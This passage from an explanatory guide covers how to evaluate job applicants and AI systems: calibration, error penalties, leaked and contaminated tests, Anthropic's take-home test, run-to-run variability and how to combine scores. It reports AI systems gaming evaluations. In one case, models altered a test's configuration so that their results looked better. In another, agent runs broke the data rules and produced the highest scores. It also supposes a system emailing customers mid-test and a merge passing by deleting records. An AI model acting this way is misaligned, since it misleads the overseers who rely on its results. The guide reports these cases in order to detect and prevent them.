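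Dunlop and colleagues also studied how over-claimers behave once hired. They advertised a well-paid online task to people who had taken part in an earlier survey, said they wanted applicants who knew about politics, and hired everyone who applied. The 259 people who did the task earned an extra dollar for each political proposal they gave an opinion on, but had to skip any they didn't know about. One proposal was nonsense, and people who had over-claimed in their applications were more likely to give an opinion on it.

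That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the task was itself a kind of over-claiming test, and similar tests tend to agree. Over-claiming did not predict how good people's opinions were, but the knowledge score from the same list did. The plant could therefore use Lena's, Marcus's and Joe's knowledge scores as a quick test of what they know about machines. Marcus's claiming score is a reason to check the rest of his application, and perhaps to give him a gearbox to work on, but it is not enough on its own to reject him.

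### Do assessors punish overconfidence when they see it?

Confident people lose credibility when others catch them in a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007; described in *The Psychologist* magazine) reports an experiment in which people judged two witnesses to a car accident. At first they believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day, they believed the unconfident one more. The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it showed that the confident witness could be sure of something and still be wrong.

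The title refers to *calibration*, the match between how sure people are and how often they turn out to be right. A well-calibrated person who is 80% sure of each answer gets about 80% of them right. In later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had people choose between two witnesses who contradicted each other. Whom they believed depended on whether a witness's confidence had been justified, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained the choice. People seem to treat confidence as a reasonable guide until they have a better one.

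Interviewers seldom learn during an interview whether an applicant is wrong about, say, bearings. The plant can check this by asking each applicant 20 short questions with known answers and having him mark the answers he is sure of. An applicant who is sure of 18 answers but gets only 9 of those right is overconfident, which the interviewers would have missed in a pleasant hour of conversation.

Employers should check their own confidence too. *Overconfidence in personnel selection* (2016) reports that people responsible for hiring were more overconfident when they had information from an unstructured interview than when they had only test scores. In a separate betting competition, students who were more overconfident won less. An interviewer could write down the chance that each new employee will do well, then compare these predictions with how the employees were doing a year later. Few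 interviewers hire enough people in one year to learn much this way, but a large employer could pool the predictions of all its interviewers.

### Making a wrong answer cost more than a blank

Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A candidate who is only 10% sure should therefore guess, because a guess gains a tenth of a point on average. If a developer uses tests like this to train a language model or to choose between versions of it, the result will tend to be a model that guesses. The firm with the customer database would then get a system that answers when it should have asked someone.

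Taking off marks for errors changes this. The SAT, an American college admissions test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question, so that blind guessing gained nothing on average. An evaluator can go further and choose how sure a system should be before it answers. Call this level *t*. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

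*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive when *p* is above *t* and negative when it is below. With *t* at .75, an error loses 3 points. Answering at 60% confidence then loses 0.6 points on average, and answering at 80% gains 0.2. The system gets the best score by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The right value of *t* depends on what mistakes cost. A failed merge costs the firm $150. If a correct merge by the system saves $5 of staff time, an error costs 30 times what a success saves, so the penalty should be 30 points, which corresponds to a *t* of about .97. A wrong address costs only $2. If a correct change saves $1, a penalty of 2 points and a *t* of .67 are enough. The system may therefore reasonably change an address at a level of confidence where it should send a merge to an employee.

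Suppose the firm gives each of two systems 100 merges and lets it pass a merge to an employee when its confidence is low. The first system attempts all 100 and gets 80 right, while the second attempts 70 and gets 66 right.

| Cost of an error | Attempts everything | Abstains from 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 80 | 66 |
| 1 point (*t* = .50) | 60 | 62 |
| 3 points (*t* = .75) | 20 | 54 |
| 30 points (*t* = .97) | −520 | −54 |

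The first system looks clearly better with no penalty but is far behind with a penalty of 3. At the firm's real penalty of 30, both systems score below 0, the score for abstaining every time, so neither should merge records without someone checking.

The table assumes that the systems behave the same way under every rule. In practice, the firm should state the rule in the instructions and run the test again for each value of *t*. A system that can judge its own chances should abstain more often as the penalty rises. If a system attempts all 100 merges whether the penalty is 1 point or 30, either it can't tell which ones are doubtful or it ignores the rule. Permission to abstain may matter a great deal. The small coding model in *Truthgate* admitted failure in every run once its instructions asked it to, so if the firm's instructions never mention abstaining, the results may depend on those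 instructions as much as on the system.

The firm should also report how often each system abstained, because a system that attempts nothing can get the same total score as one whose gains and losses cancel out.

### Checking calibration from 100 answers

The penalty rule shows only whether the system's confidence was above or below the line. To see whether its confidence is accurate, the firm can ask for a percentage with each answer, put answers with similar percentages together, and count how many in each group were right. For 100 questions about how the database works, the results might be:

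| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Number right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 20 | 60% | 11 | 55% |
| 70–89% | 30 | 80% | 21 | 70% |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 41 | 82% |

The system's average confidence was 84%, but it got only 73% of the answers right, so it was overconfident by 11 points. The 5-point gap in the group of 20 and the 10-point gap in the group of 30 could easily be luck. The gap in the last row is much harder to explain that way. If the system had been 96% likely to be right, the firm would expect about two errors in 50, and it found nine.

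This matters most to a firm that plans to check only the doubtful answers, because it would not check the 50 most confident ones. The firm might try to correct the stated confidence by treating "96%" as 82% and "80%" as 70%. Under the rule with *t* at .75, the system should then abstain on the middle group, where answering loses 0.2 points on average. But the firm should first test the correction on new questions, since it comes from a small sample and may not hold for another subject or a new version of the model.

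An evaluator needs to check both whether a system's confidence is calibrated and whether it is higher for answers that are more often right. The system in the table does at least give higher percentages to those answers. A system that gave every answer in the table a confidence of 73% would be perfectly calibrated, but the firm couldn't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. The mechanics who all overrated themselves by two points had the reverse problem, because their ratings ranked them correctly but were too high.

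The firm should record the model's confidence in the form its staff will see. If they will read sentences, a percentage that appears only in the test won't help them, and readers tend to trust confident wording whether or not it is justified. The firm could instead group answers by phrases such as "I am sure" and "probably", and count how often the answers in each group are right. It could also ask each question 20 times and use the share of runs that agree as a measure of confidence. This measure doesn't depend on what the model says about its own confidence, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

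### Invented terms and false premises for an AI system

Over-claiming lists work for AI systems with one change. The evaluator should ask the model to explain each term, not just whether it is familiar with it, which the model can answer in a word. The firm might list 20 real settings from its database software and 20 invented ones, and ask what each one does. A model that explains an invented setting is bluffing or has confused it with a real one. Either way, an employee who followed the explanation would waste time.

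Suppose one model correctly explains 19 of 20 real settings but also explains 8 of 20 invented ones, while another correctly explains 15 of the real ones and says it doesn't recognise any of the invented ones. The formula used for the mechanics gives the first model a knowledge score of .95 − .40 = .55 and the second a score of .75. Some of the real settings need to be obscure. Otherwise a model could score well by rejecting anything unusual, and in use it would tell staff that a real setting doesn't exist.

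An evaluator can also put a false premise in a question, similar to the planted instruction that contradicted the firm's written rules. For example, the evaluator might ask, "Why does our database delete its backups after 30 days?" when the firm keeps them for a year. A good answer points out the mistake. Some questions should have true premises, to catch a model that disputes everything.

During the test, the system should have the same documentation and search tools it will have in use. Looking up a term would spoil the test for an applicant, but the firm wants an AI system to look terms up. A model that searches, finds nothing and reports this has done better than one that knew all the real settings and guessed at the rest.

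The research on people is less helpful for interpreting the results. Students who over-claimed in one subject tended to over-claim in others, so their answers about a list of historical names could help predict how they would talk about science. We can't assume the same of a model, which may have been trained to admit ignorance about famous people but not about database settings. Its behaviour may also change with the instructions. The invented terms should therefore come from the work the system will do. The experiments with job applicants also suggest this, though for a different reason.

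### When an honest system still can't do the job

All these tests are good at catching bluffing. They quickly expose a system that invents settings, answers when it should abstain, or is wrong on a fifth of the answers it rates as nearly certain. Each test takes little work because someone knows the answers in advance.

Checking a system's confidence against its results can't show that the system is competent. A model that attempts 5 merges in 100, gets them all right and passes the other 95 to an employee is behaving well, but it would still leave the firm's staff with 2,850 of the year's 3,000 merges. A system that predicts a 10% chance of success on every task and succeeds at a tenth of them is also perfectly calibrated, but it fails too often to be worth hiring.

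Calibration on questions may not extend to work, either. A model might report low confidence when asked about an unfamiliar setting, but high confidence in work that has just dropped an order. The firm should therefore ask the system to estimate the percentage chance that each merge in the work-sample test will pass every check, and compare the estimates with the results. If 100 merges that the system rated at 97% or higher all pass, the firm can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such merges will fail. It can then let the system do such merges without review and count how many are left for its staff.

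## Protecting the test from coaching, leaks and outside help

A run of 100 perfect merges is good evidence only if the system did them unaided and hadn't seen them before. Candidates can score higher without being more competent if they have practised that type of question, know the actual questions, or get help during the test. Employers have faced all three problems, though researchers know much more about practice than about cheating.

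### Practice and coaching

People who retake an ability test usually do better. Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues (2007), in *Retesting in selection*, pooled 107 samples totalling more than 134,000 people and found an average gain of .26 standard deviations. According to a review by Sommer and Arendasy (2025), *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, the gain averages about .4 when the second test is identical to the first and .22 when it is a new version. Practising on sample questions raises scores by .22 to .40, and coaching by .33 to .64. Explaining how the test works makes people less anxious but hardly changes their scores.

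If 10% of unprepared applicants would reach an employer's pass mark, a gain of .34 would raise a randomly chosen applicant's chance of passing to 17%, and a gain of .64 would raise it to 26%. Practice doesn't seem to improve applicants' broader abilities. Sommer and Arendasy think applicants learn more efficient ways to solve one type of question.

Employers may still lose little by allowing retakes. Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr (2002), in *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, studied 4,726 people who had failed to get into a US law enforcement agency and took the same verbal test again, usually about a year later. Their scores rose by .34 standard deviations on the second attempt. Some of that gain would have occurred without practice, because people who fail a test have, on average, had worse luck than people who pass. Of the 1,515 recruits the agency eventually admitted, 42%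 had needed more than one attempt. These recruits did slightly better in training than those who got in with the same score the first time, though they should have done worse if practice had merely inflated their scores. This may be because people who keep applying are more motivated.

### Leaked questions

Knowing the actual questions helps far more. In *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education*, Ranger, Schmidt and Wolgast (2020) gave 733 education students a 20-question mock psychology exam. The day before, 39 of them had worked on eight of those questions and received the correct answers, supposedly as part of a study of learning strategies. They ran the experiment in two successive years, with different leaked questions each year.

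| Share answered correctly | Leaked questions, 2019 | New questions, 2019 | Leaked questions, 2020 | New questions, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who had seen the leaked questions | 93% | 58% | 97% | 60% |
| Other students | 49% | 60% | 53% | 59% |

In 2019 the leak raised the average score on the whole exam from 55% to 72%, although these students were no better than the others at questions they hadn't seen.

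Having seen a question before sometimes helps only a little. *The Impact of Repeated Exposure to Items* (2015) reports on 988 candidates who took the American Board of Family Medicine's certification exam twice in a year, with 99 questions appearing both times. On the second attempt, they scored less than one percentage point higher on the repeated questions than on the new ones. They changed about 15% of the repeated answers from wrong to right and about 11% from right to wrong. These candidates presumably had no answer key and had to remember the questions for months, whereas the students had the answers and needed to remember them only overnight. An employer can therefore probably reuse a test until someone starts circulating the answers.

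People circulate test answers, often for money. UPI's *Web sites offer test answers 'cheap'* (2007), citing newspaper reports, described a site in Pakistan that made about $10 million a year selling answers to technology tests. According to the same reports, thousands of US soldiers had cheated on certification exams.

In a more recent case, the organisers of the US medical licensing exams voided the passing scores of 832 people linked to Nepal. The Hospitalist describes the evidence from court documents. In 2022 the average score on one exam was 240 at the Nepal test centre, while no other centre in the world averaged above 227. Candidates there answered unusually fast, and many gave the same wrong answers, which is harder to explain innocently than good students agreeing on right ones. The number of candidates also rose sharply just before new questions came into use.

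These patterns are strong evidence of a leak, but they can't show that each of the 832 cheated. The USMLE programme, which runs the exams, required them to take a new exam to validate their results. That gives honest candidates a way to clear themselves, although they may lose months of their careers. Statistical checks are better at revealing a leak than at identifying everyone who benefited. In Ranger and colleagues' experiment, an automatic method that used response times and changed answers caught only 42% of the cheats and wrongly flagged 1% of honest students.

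### Help during the test

In a remote interview, an applicant can have a language model open on another screen without the interviewer knowing. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) allows applicants to use AI to polish an application they have drafted themselves and to prepare for interviews. They may not use it in live interviews or on take-home tests unless Anthropic says otherwise.

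Such rules are clear, but they mainly restrain honest applicants. If others use AI anyway, the employer will tend to hire them instead. Watching applicants more closely would make cheating harder, but being watched may also make some good programmers do worse. The employer can avoid both problems by letting everyone use AI, which also makes the test more like the job. Anthropic tried this with one of its tests.

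### How Claude kept beating Anthropic's test

In late 2023 Anthropic needed more performance engineers, who make programs run faster on specialised chips. More promising people applied than the company could interview, so one of its engineers, Tristan Hume, spent two weeks designing a take-home test. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, which Hume published in January 2026, describes what happened to the test.

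The test gives candidates a simulated chip and a slow program that runs on it. They have to make the program finish in as few clock cycles (the chip's basic time steps) as possible. Hume wanted the task to resemble the job and to allow many separate improvements, so that the result wouldn't depend on one lucky insight. He also included more than even strong candidates could finish. The test required no knowledge of AI, because good engineers could learn that later. Candidates had four hours, worked in their own editor with nobody watching, and could use AI. Hume expected a long problem to be too hard for a model to solve completely.

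More than 1,000 people took the test, and Anthropic hired dozens of them. The highest scorer in the first group soon found a way around a software bug that was holding up a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, and their CVs alone might not have got them hired. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish the test's validity, since nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done.

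By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole problem to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then did better than almost all of them in the same time. Hume used Opus 4 to find where it began to struggle, and started a second version of the test from that point. He also cut the time limit from four hours to two, because finding a long enough free slot was delaying applications by weeks.

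The second version lasted several months. When Hume gave it to an early copy of Claude Opus 4.5, the model reached Anthropic's pass mark in under an hour, then stopped because it had concluded that the chip couldn't move data to and from memory fast enough for the program to run any faster. Most people reach the same conclusion. Hume told the model how few cycles were achievable, but not how to achieve them. After a while it found a way around the limit and kept improving the program. After two hours its score matched the best that any person had managed in that time, and that person had relied heavily on Claude 4.

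Hume's hint contained no engineering, but it showed that there was something left to find, which an engineer with a new problem usually doesn't know. Anthropic later confirmed in a more rigorous set-up that Opus 4.5 could beat people within two hours, though Hume doesn't mention whether the model got a target there too. After Anthropic published the original test, matthewtejo reported in *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge* that Claude Code also got stuck, and that it reached 1,514 cycles only after he had worked out some of the main ideas himself.

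An evaluator should first test a system without hints, and record any later result with hints separately. If telling the system what is achievable raises its score a great deal, the firm could put targets in the system's instructions, but only for work where someone knows the right target.

Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI or requiring candidates to do substantially better than Claude alone. He thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and he wanted candidates to show what they could contribute with AI available, as it would be on the job. With the higher bar, candidates might do best to sit back and watch Claude work, because people typically spent half of the two hours understanding the task.

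He then tried a harder problem from his own work, which involved rearranging data without creating conflicts in the chip's memory. Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty with an approach he hadn't considered. He changed the problem to rule out that approach, and the model fell short at first but solved the new version when he gave it more time to think. Engineers had struggled with similar problems on many kinds of chip, so Claude had probably learned from many examples of them.

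Finally, Hume made a set of puzzles inspired by programming games from the studio Zachtronics. Candidates can use only a tiny set of unusual instructions and must solve each puzzle in as few instructions as possible. They get no tools for seeing what their program is doing, so they must decide whether to spend time building some. Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle Hume tried first, and his colleagues could outperform it on the full set. He reports that candidates' early scores correlated well with the quality of their past work. There seems to be no public report of a later model beating these puzzles, but Anthropic has released much stronger models since January, and one of them may be able to.

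By October 2026, another Anthropic manager had stopped giving candidates coding interviews. Rieseberg (2026) explains in *Hunger beats tenure* that he did so because Claude is now better at the problems, and because his most effective engineers succeed regardless of how well they do on them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment over technical expertise.

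Anthropic is an unusual employer because by August its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Other companies may not need to change their hiring as much. Judgment is also harder to score than a working program. A company that replaces its coding test with an informal conversation about judgment will be relying on an unstructured interview again, which will favor good talkers.

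### Realism against novelty

Hume regrets that his puzzles are less like the job, but concludes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have." A realistic task resembles work that many people have already done and written about, so a model has probably learned how to do it. A strange task removes much of that advantage but is a poorer sample of the work. Anthropic's performance engineers now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, and checking and simplifying Claude's code. Puzzles with a tiny instruction set involve little of this. A high score mostly shows that someone reasons well about unfamiliar problems, and Anthropic will have to check that such people also do the job well.

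Anthropic wanted to know what a person could add to Claude, so it had to look for tasks that Claude couldn't do. The firm with the customer database is testing an AI system, and it wants that system to use everything it learned in training. If the system merges records well because it has learned from thousands of similar merges, that is fine, provided the firm's own merges are similar too. A model might fail all of Hume's puzzles and still merge records very well. The firm should therefore keep its test realistic and change only the details that a system could have memorised. It needs unfamiliar tasks only to the extent that the real work will include them.

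### How an AI system's score can rise without competence

When an AI system's training data include the test questions or close variants of them, the leak is called *contamination*. Public benchmarks are especially vulnerable because people copy and discuss them online, often with the answers. A contaminated model is like Ranger and colleagues' students, except that its developer may not know about the leak.

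A model that can search the web may also find answers during the test. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes rerunning 11 problems after blocking the sources of leaked answers. The model still solved eight. The leaks may explain the other three, although a model can also fail on a second attempt by chance. So an evaluator shouldn't assume that a model would have failed every question whose answer it could have found.

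Developers can also train a model for a benchmark without using any of its questions, which is closer to coaching. They might train it on thousands of similar tasks, or make several versions and release the one with the highest score. Searching the training data for copied questions wouldn't reveal either practice.

Models can also cheat by exploiting the grader. In the notes to its published test, Anthropic (2026) warned that every first-day entry below 1,300 cycles was invalid because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. The notes give an example in which a model rewrites the program to use several of the simulated chip's processing cores, but the program runs no faster. The model then finds that the number of cores is set to one and "fixes" this as a bug, although Anthropic had chosen the setting deliberately. The people who submitted these entries may not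 have known that anything was wrong.

The firm can prevent this trick by keeping its checks where the system can't edit them and running a clean copy of them on the finished work. It should also look closely at any score that seems too good, since a merge program might pass by deleting the difficult records.

Extra computing time can work like outside help. In Anthropic's published results, Claude Opus 4.5's solution needed 1,579 cycles after two hours in an automated set-up, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's needed 1,548 after many more hours. A buyer who saw only these two scores might think Sonnet was better at engineering, but Opus got down to 1,363 with an improved set-up and many hours.

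### What the remedies cost

The most obvious protection is to keep the questions private, but an evaluator testing a model that runs on its developer's computers has to send the questions there. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their private questions from that model because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. A developer can keep prompts without training on them, but an evaluator who has spent months writing questions may not want to take that risk. Private questions are also hard for outsiders to check, so errors in the answer key can remain for years. The firm could agree on terms for storing and using its data before the test, and keep a second set of questions for the final decision.

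Questions written after the model's training ended can't have been in its training data, but they are expensive to produce. Sommer and Arendasy describe the usual process for ability tests, in which trained experts write each question, other experts review it, and the test's makers try it out on people to measure its difficulty. If the firm skips the last step, it won't know whether a model scores lower on the new questions because the old ones were in its training data or because the new ones are harder.

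One way to tell is to give both sets to an older model that its developer finished training before anyone published the benchmark. The results might look like this:

| | Published questions | Fresh questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate model | 92% | 78% | 14 points |
| Older model | 70% | 66% | 4 points |

The older model can't have learned the published questions in training, so its lower score on the fresh ones suggests that they are about four points harder. The remaining 10 points of the candidate's drop are a rough estimate of how much contamination or training towards the benchmark has inflated its score. A 10-point difference could easily be luck with only 100 questions in each set. Luck would be an unlikely explanation with 1,000 in each, but few firms can afford to write that many. Whatever caused the drop, the 78% is the better guide to how the candidate will do on questions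 it hasn't seen.

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones, but the kind of alteration matters. Test designers distinguish *incidentals*, features that don't affect how hard a question is, from *radicals*, which do. In a merge, the customers' names are usually incidental, while an email address that two customers share is a radical. Sommer and Arendasy report that when a retest changes only surface features, people often gain almost as much as they would from an identical test, because the method they learned still works.

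The firm could make both kinds of change. If a model's score drops when only the names change, the model had probably memorised particular answers. If the score drops only when two customers share an address, the model may have learned a method that works only for simple merges, or the new merges may be harder. Someone who knows the work therefore has to do the altered tasks as well, and check that each one still has a correct answer. A program can change thousands of names in a minute, but a person may need an hour to check a few dozen changes to the rules.

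Entirely novel tasks give the best protection against memorised answers and familiar methods, but they can be less realistic and they lose their value over time. In *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, the blogger derekjames describes a ten-room adventure game he built to test new models. He first wrote about the game in April 2026, and Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, solved it. The model may have been good enough to do so unaided, but he had already published articles about the game, so a leak is also possible. A firm that relies on novelty should expect to replace its tasks with each new generation of models.

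Most firms will probably get the best tests for the effort by altering their own past work. Old merges from a private database, for example, are realistic and unlikely to be on the web, and the firm already knows the correct results. Its experts can then spend their time on a few new tasks that test for the most damaging failures.

### Why practising the format can mislead more in a model

An applicant who practises for a few evenings gets used to the format and makes fewer careless mistakes, so the score may better reflect what they can do. The benefit also levels off. The police applicants who took their test four times did no better on the fourth attempt than on the third. An employer can make the test fairer by giving everyone the same sample questions.

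Nobody knows whether the gains level off at a similarly harmless point for a model, which can practise on a far larger scale. The model may also learn things that help only in the test's format. In a multiple-choice exam, for instance, it could learn what kinds of options question writers tend to make correct. A person can learn a little of this too. This skill won't help the system at the firm, where nobody will ask it to choose between four possible merges.

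The same gain also distorts a ranking more when the candidates' scores are close. Job applicants differ widely, so a gain of a quarter of a standard deviation reorders people with similar scores but rarely lifts a weak applicant to the top. Leading models often differ by only two or three percentage points on a benchmark, so a little extra practice with the format could decide which comes first.

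The firm can check for this by giving each system the same merges in two forms, such as a tidy specification like those in public benchmarks and a hurried email from an employee who mentions the shared address only in the last line. Both should contain all the information the system needs. If the firm's staff will be sending emails, and a system merges 95% of the records correctly from the specifications but 80% from the emails, the firm should judge the system by the 80% figure.

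## Combining results, setting the bar and running a trial period

The firm with the customer database now has several scores for each AI system, and the food-processing plant has several for each mechanic. The scores may conflict, and luck affects all of them to some degree. Before comparing candidates, an employer needs to know how much a candidate's score would change on another attempt.

### How much one candidate's scores vary

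Programmers who practise on interviewing.io often do several interviews, each with a different interviewer. In *Technical interview performance is kind of arbitrary. Here’s the data*, Lerner analysed 299 interviews with people who had done at least two. On the site's four-point scale, a 3 generally counted as a pass. Only about a quarter of the people got consistent scores, and many who got a 4 in one interview got a 2 in another. People who averaged about 3 failed up to 22% of their interviews. Correcting for interviewer strictness didn't reduce the variation. In a later analysis of 1,316 interviews, *technical interview performance really is kind of arbitrary*, the share of people with consistent scores was lower, at a fifth.

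Some of this variation is real, since people practise in order to improve and some questions suit them better than others. But an employer that holds a single interview can't tell a bad day from a bad programmer. Suppose a good programmer fails 22% of interviews, a weak one passes 30%, and luck in one interview has no connection with luck in the next:

| Rule | Good programmer rejected | Weak programmer accepted |
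|---|---|---|
| Pass one interview | 22% | 30% |
| Pass at least two of three | 12% | 22% |
| Pass all three | 53% | 3% |

Taking the majority result of three interviews reduces the chance of both hiring a weak programmer and rejecting a good one. Requiring a pass in all three keeps out nearly all the weak programmers, but also more than half of the good ones.

AI systems' scores also vary when the same test is repeated. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 set-ups of coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each set-up's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, which should in theory make a model produce the same text every time. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). A small difference in phrasing then led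 one run to search a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the wider search led to a working fix.

An average success rate also doesn't show how consistent a system is. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats these as answers to three different questions. The 52.9% should matter most to a firm that can detect failures and try again, and the 15.5% to one that needs the same job done correctly every day.

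A system's performance can also depend on how a task is worded. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models each task five times, and also in five different wordings. A customer might write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan", and a reliable system would treat both requests the same way. Many models did worse when the wording changed, though most coped well with simulated technical faults. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability. The newest models tested came out in mid-2026, so current ones may be more reliable, but an evaluator would have to check.

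### How many tasks and repeats a decision needs

The number of tasks depends on the size of the difference that would change the decision. If each system attempts each task once, the firm needs roughly this many different tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

| True success rates of the two systems | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 60 |
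| 90% and 80% | 200 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 |

Giving both systems the same tasks usually reduces these numbers, because neither can get an easier set.

If the firm can run 500 attempts per system, it should mostly use them on different tasks. The results for DeepSWE-preview imply that about half the variation in its successes came from differences between tasks and half from chance differences between runs. With the same split and a true success rate of 90%, a score from 100 tasks attempted five times each would typically be off by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 500 tasks attempted once each. It is still worth repeating a few dozen tasks to see whether the system fails at random or always on the same ones.

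Sometimes the job is a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights, with 52 runs for each of six pairings of agent software and model. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking the pairings reliably would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each. But taking the best of three attempts consistently produced a better program than taking the first. A firm that needs one good program can therefore make a few attempts and keep the best, though it would need many more to decide which system to buy.

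### Adding up scores or forming an overall judgment

After scoring candidates, most employers discuss them and form an overall impression. They could instead decide in advance how much each score counts and add up the weighted scores. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies that compared the two methods using nearly the same information. For job performance, formulas had an average validity of .44 and expert judgment .28. Given two randomly chosen candidates, a formula would pick the better worker about 65% of the time and an expert about 59%. The experts did worse even though they knew the jobs and organisations and, in many cases, had more information than the formula used.

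The formulas predicted job performance better in all nine samples, but the average gap may be larger than most employers would see. The two biggest gaps came from samples of 91 and 35 people, in which researchers had fitted the weights to the data. In the five samples that weighted every score equally, the gap was between .07 and .12, which is still worthwhile because adding up a few scores takes little effort. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, an older review by Grove, Zald and colleagues of predictions about health and behaviour, found formulas about 10% more accurate on average.

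Experts lose accuracy mainly because they are inconsistent. An interviewer might forgive one mechanic's weak gearbox test because he has 20 years' experience, then hold a similar result against the next. Kuncel and colleagues describe research in which a formula using an expert's own average weights predicted better than the expert did. This inconsistency comes from the people judging, so it probably also affects people who judge AI systems.

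An employer without hundreds of past cases can still set the weights by taking them from published research or asking several experts, as Kuncel and colleagues suggest. A harder objection is that a formula leaves out anything its author didn't foresee. If a system emails customers during a test of database merges, the firm shouldn't accept it just because its merge score was high. Reviewers should be able to override the formula, provided they write down why. The firm can then check a year later whether the overrides improved its decisions.

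### When a good average hides a serious failure

Adding up scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. That is reasonable for a mechanic who is slow but careful, but not for one who is excellent at everything except locking off the power. Here are possible results for two systems on the firm's four database tasks, with the costs estimated earlier for each kind of failure:

| | System A | System B |
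|---|---|---|
| Address corrections | 99% | 90% |
| Merges | 97% | 88% |
| Structural changes | 94% | 85% |
| Restores from backup | 70% | 93% |
| Simple average | 90% | 89% |
| Expected yearly cost of failures | $650,000 | $288,000 |

System A has the higher average but would cost more than twice as much, almost entirely because of failed restores. Weighting the tasks by cost would lead the firm to choose System B, which would still fail one restore in 14. A minimum standard of, say, 99% on restores would rule both systems out of that task. The firm could then leave restores to an employee and choose a system for the other three tasks. System A is clearly better on those three, with expected failures costing $50,000 a year against $148,000 for System B.

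For a similar reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate hard requirement. A system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine in an average.

The employer should apply such requirements before ranking anyone. In the flight-delay experiment, ten of 312 runs broke the rules about which data the program could use, for example by training it on data reserved for checking it. Those ten included the seven highest scores, so a team that picked the top result without reading the code would have chosen one of them.

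Minimum standards also reject good candidates, because luck affects every test result. A competent candidate with a 90% chance of passing each of four tests has only a 66% chance of passing all four, if luck on each test is independent. With ten tests, the chance falls to 35%. The firm should therefore set minimums only for tasks where failure does serious harm, and retest candidates who narrowly miss.

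### Base rates and screens that share a mistake

A screen's result also depends on how many of the applicants were competent to begin with. Suppose 100 mechanics apply to the plant and 20 of them are competent. An interview passes 80% of the competent ones and 30% of the others, so 16 of the 40 who pass are competent. The plant then gives those 40 a work sample. These are averages over many rounds of hiring:

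| | Competent | Not competent | Share competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Passed the interview | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| Also passed a work sample that passes 80% and 10% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 84% |
| Also passed a work sample that passes 80% and 60% | 12.8 | 14.4 | 47% |

The last row shows what can happen when good talkers do well on both screens. Many of the 24 weak mechanics who passed the interview did so by talking well, so they are not typical of weak mechanics. If the plant scores the work sample by listening to each mechanic present his repair, most of them may talk their way through again. If it runs the repaired gearbox for an hour instead, talking well is much less likely to get them through.

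The plant might not notice this problem when it tries out the work sample. If the test passes 60% of the 24 weak mechanics who talk well and none of the other 56, it passes 14.4 of all 80 weak mechanics, or 18%, which looks fairly strict. But the plant will give the test only to people who have already passed the interview.

In general, if a share *b* of candidates are competent, and a screen passes a share *s* of the competent and *f* of the rest, the share of competent candidates among those who pass is

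*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If only 5 of the 100 applicants were competent mechanics, the interview and the better work sample together would raise the share to 53%. An AI evaluator rarely knows *b*, but none of six leading models met Epoch AI's employee standard on any task, so a firm with similar work had good reason to assume a low value.

*Interviewing is a noisy prediction problem*, written by someone who has held about 2,000 interviews, recommends choosing measures that have little correlation with one another. Two AI benchmarks with different names can still be correlated if the same language model grades both, because it may reward the same confident style twice. Checking the database itself after a merge would be a better second screen than another written answer.

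The employer also has to decide how sure it needs to be. If hiring a bad mechanic costs the plant $40,000 and turning away a good one costs $10,000, it should hire only when the chance that the applicant is competent is above 80%. It should therefore hire from the 84% group but not the 47% group. Lerner observes that large technology companies can tolerate rejecting many good applicants because they have so many others. A firm choosing an AI system can often tolerate rejecting a good one too, since a better version may come out within months.

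### Checking the screen against later performance

An employer *validates* a screen by checking whether candidates who scored higher went on to do better work. The plant could keep every new mechanic's test scores, record the quality of his repairs for a year, and correlate the two. It would need many mechanics. The usual 95% interval for a correlation *r* among *n* candidates comes from calculating

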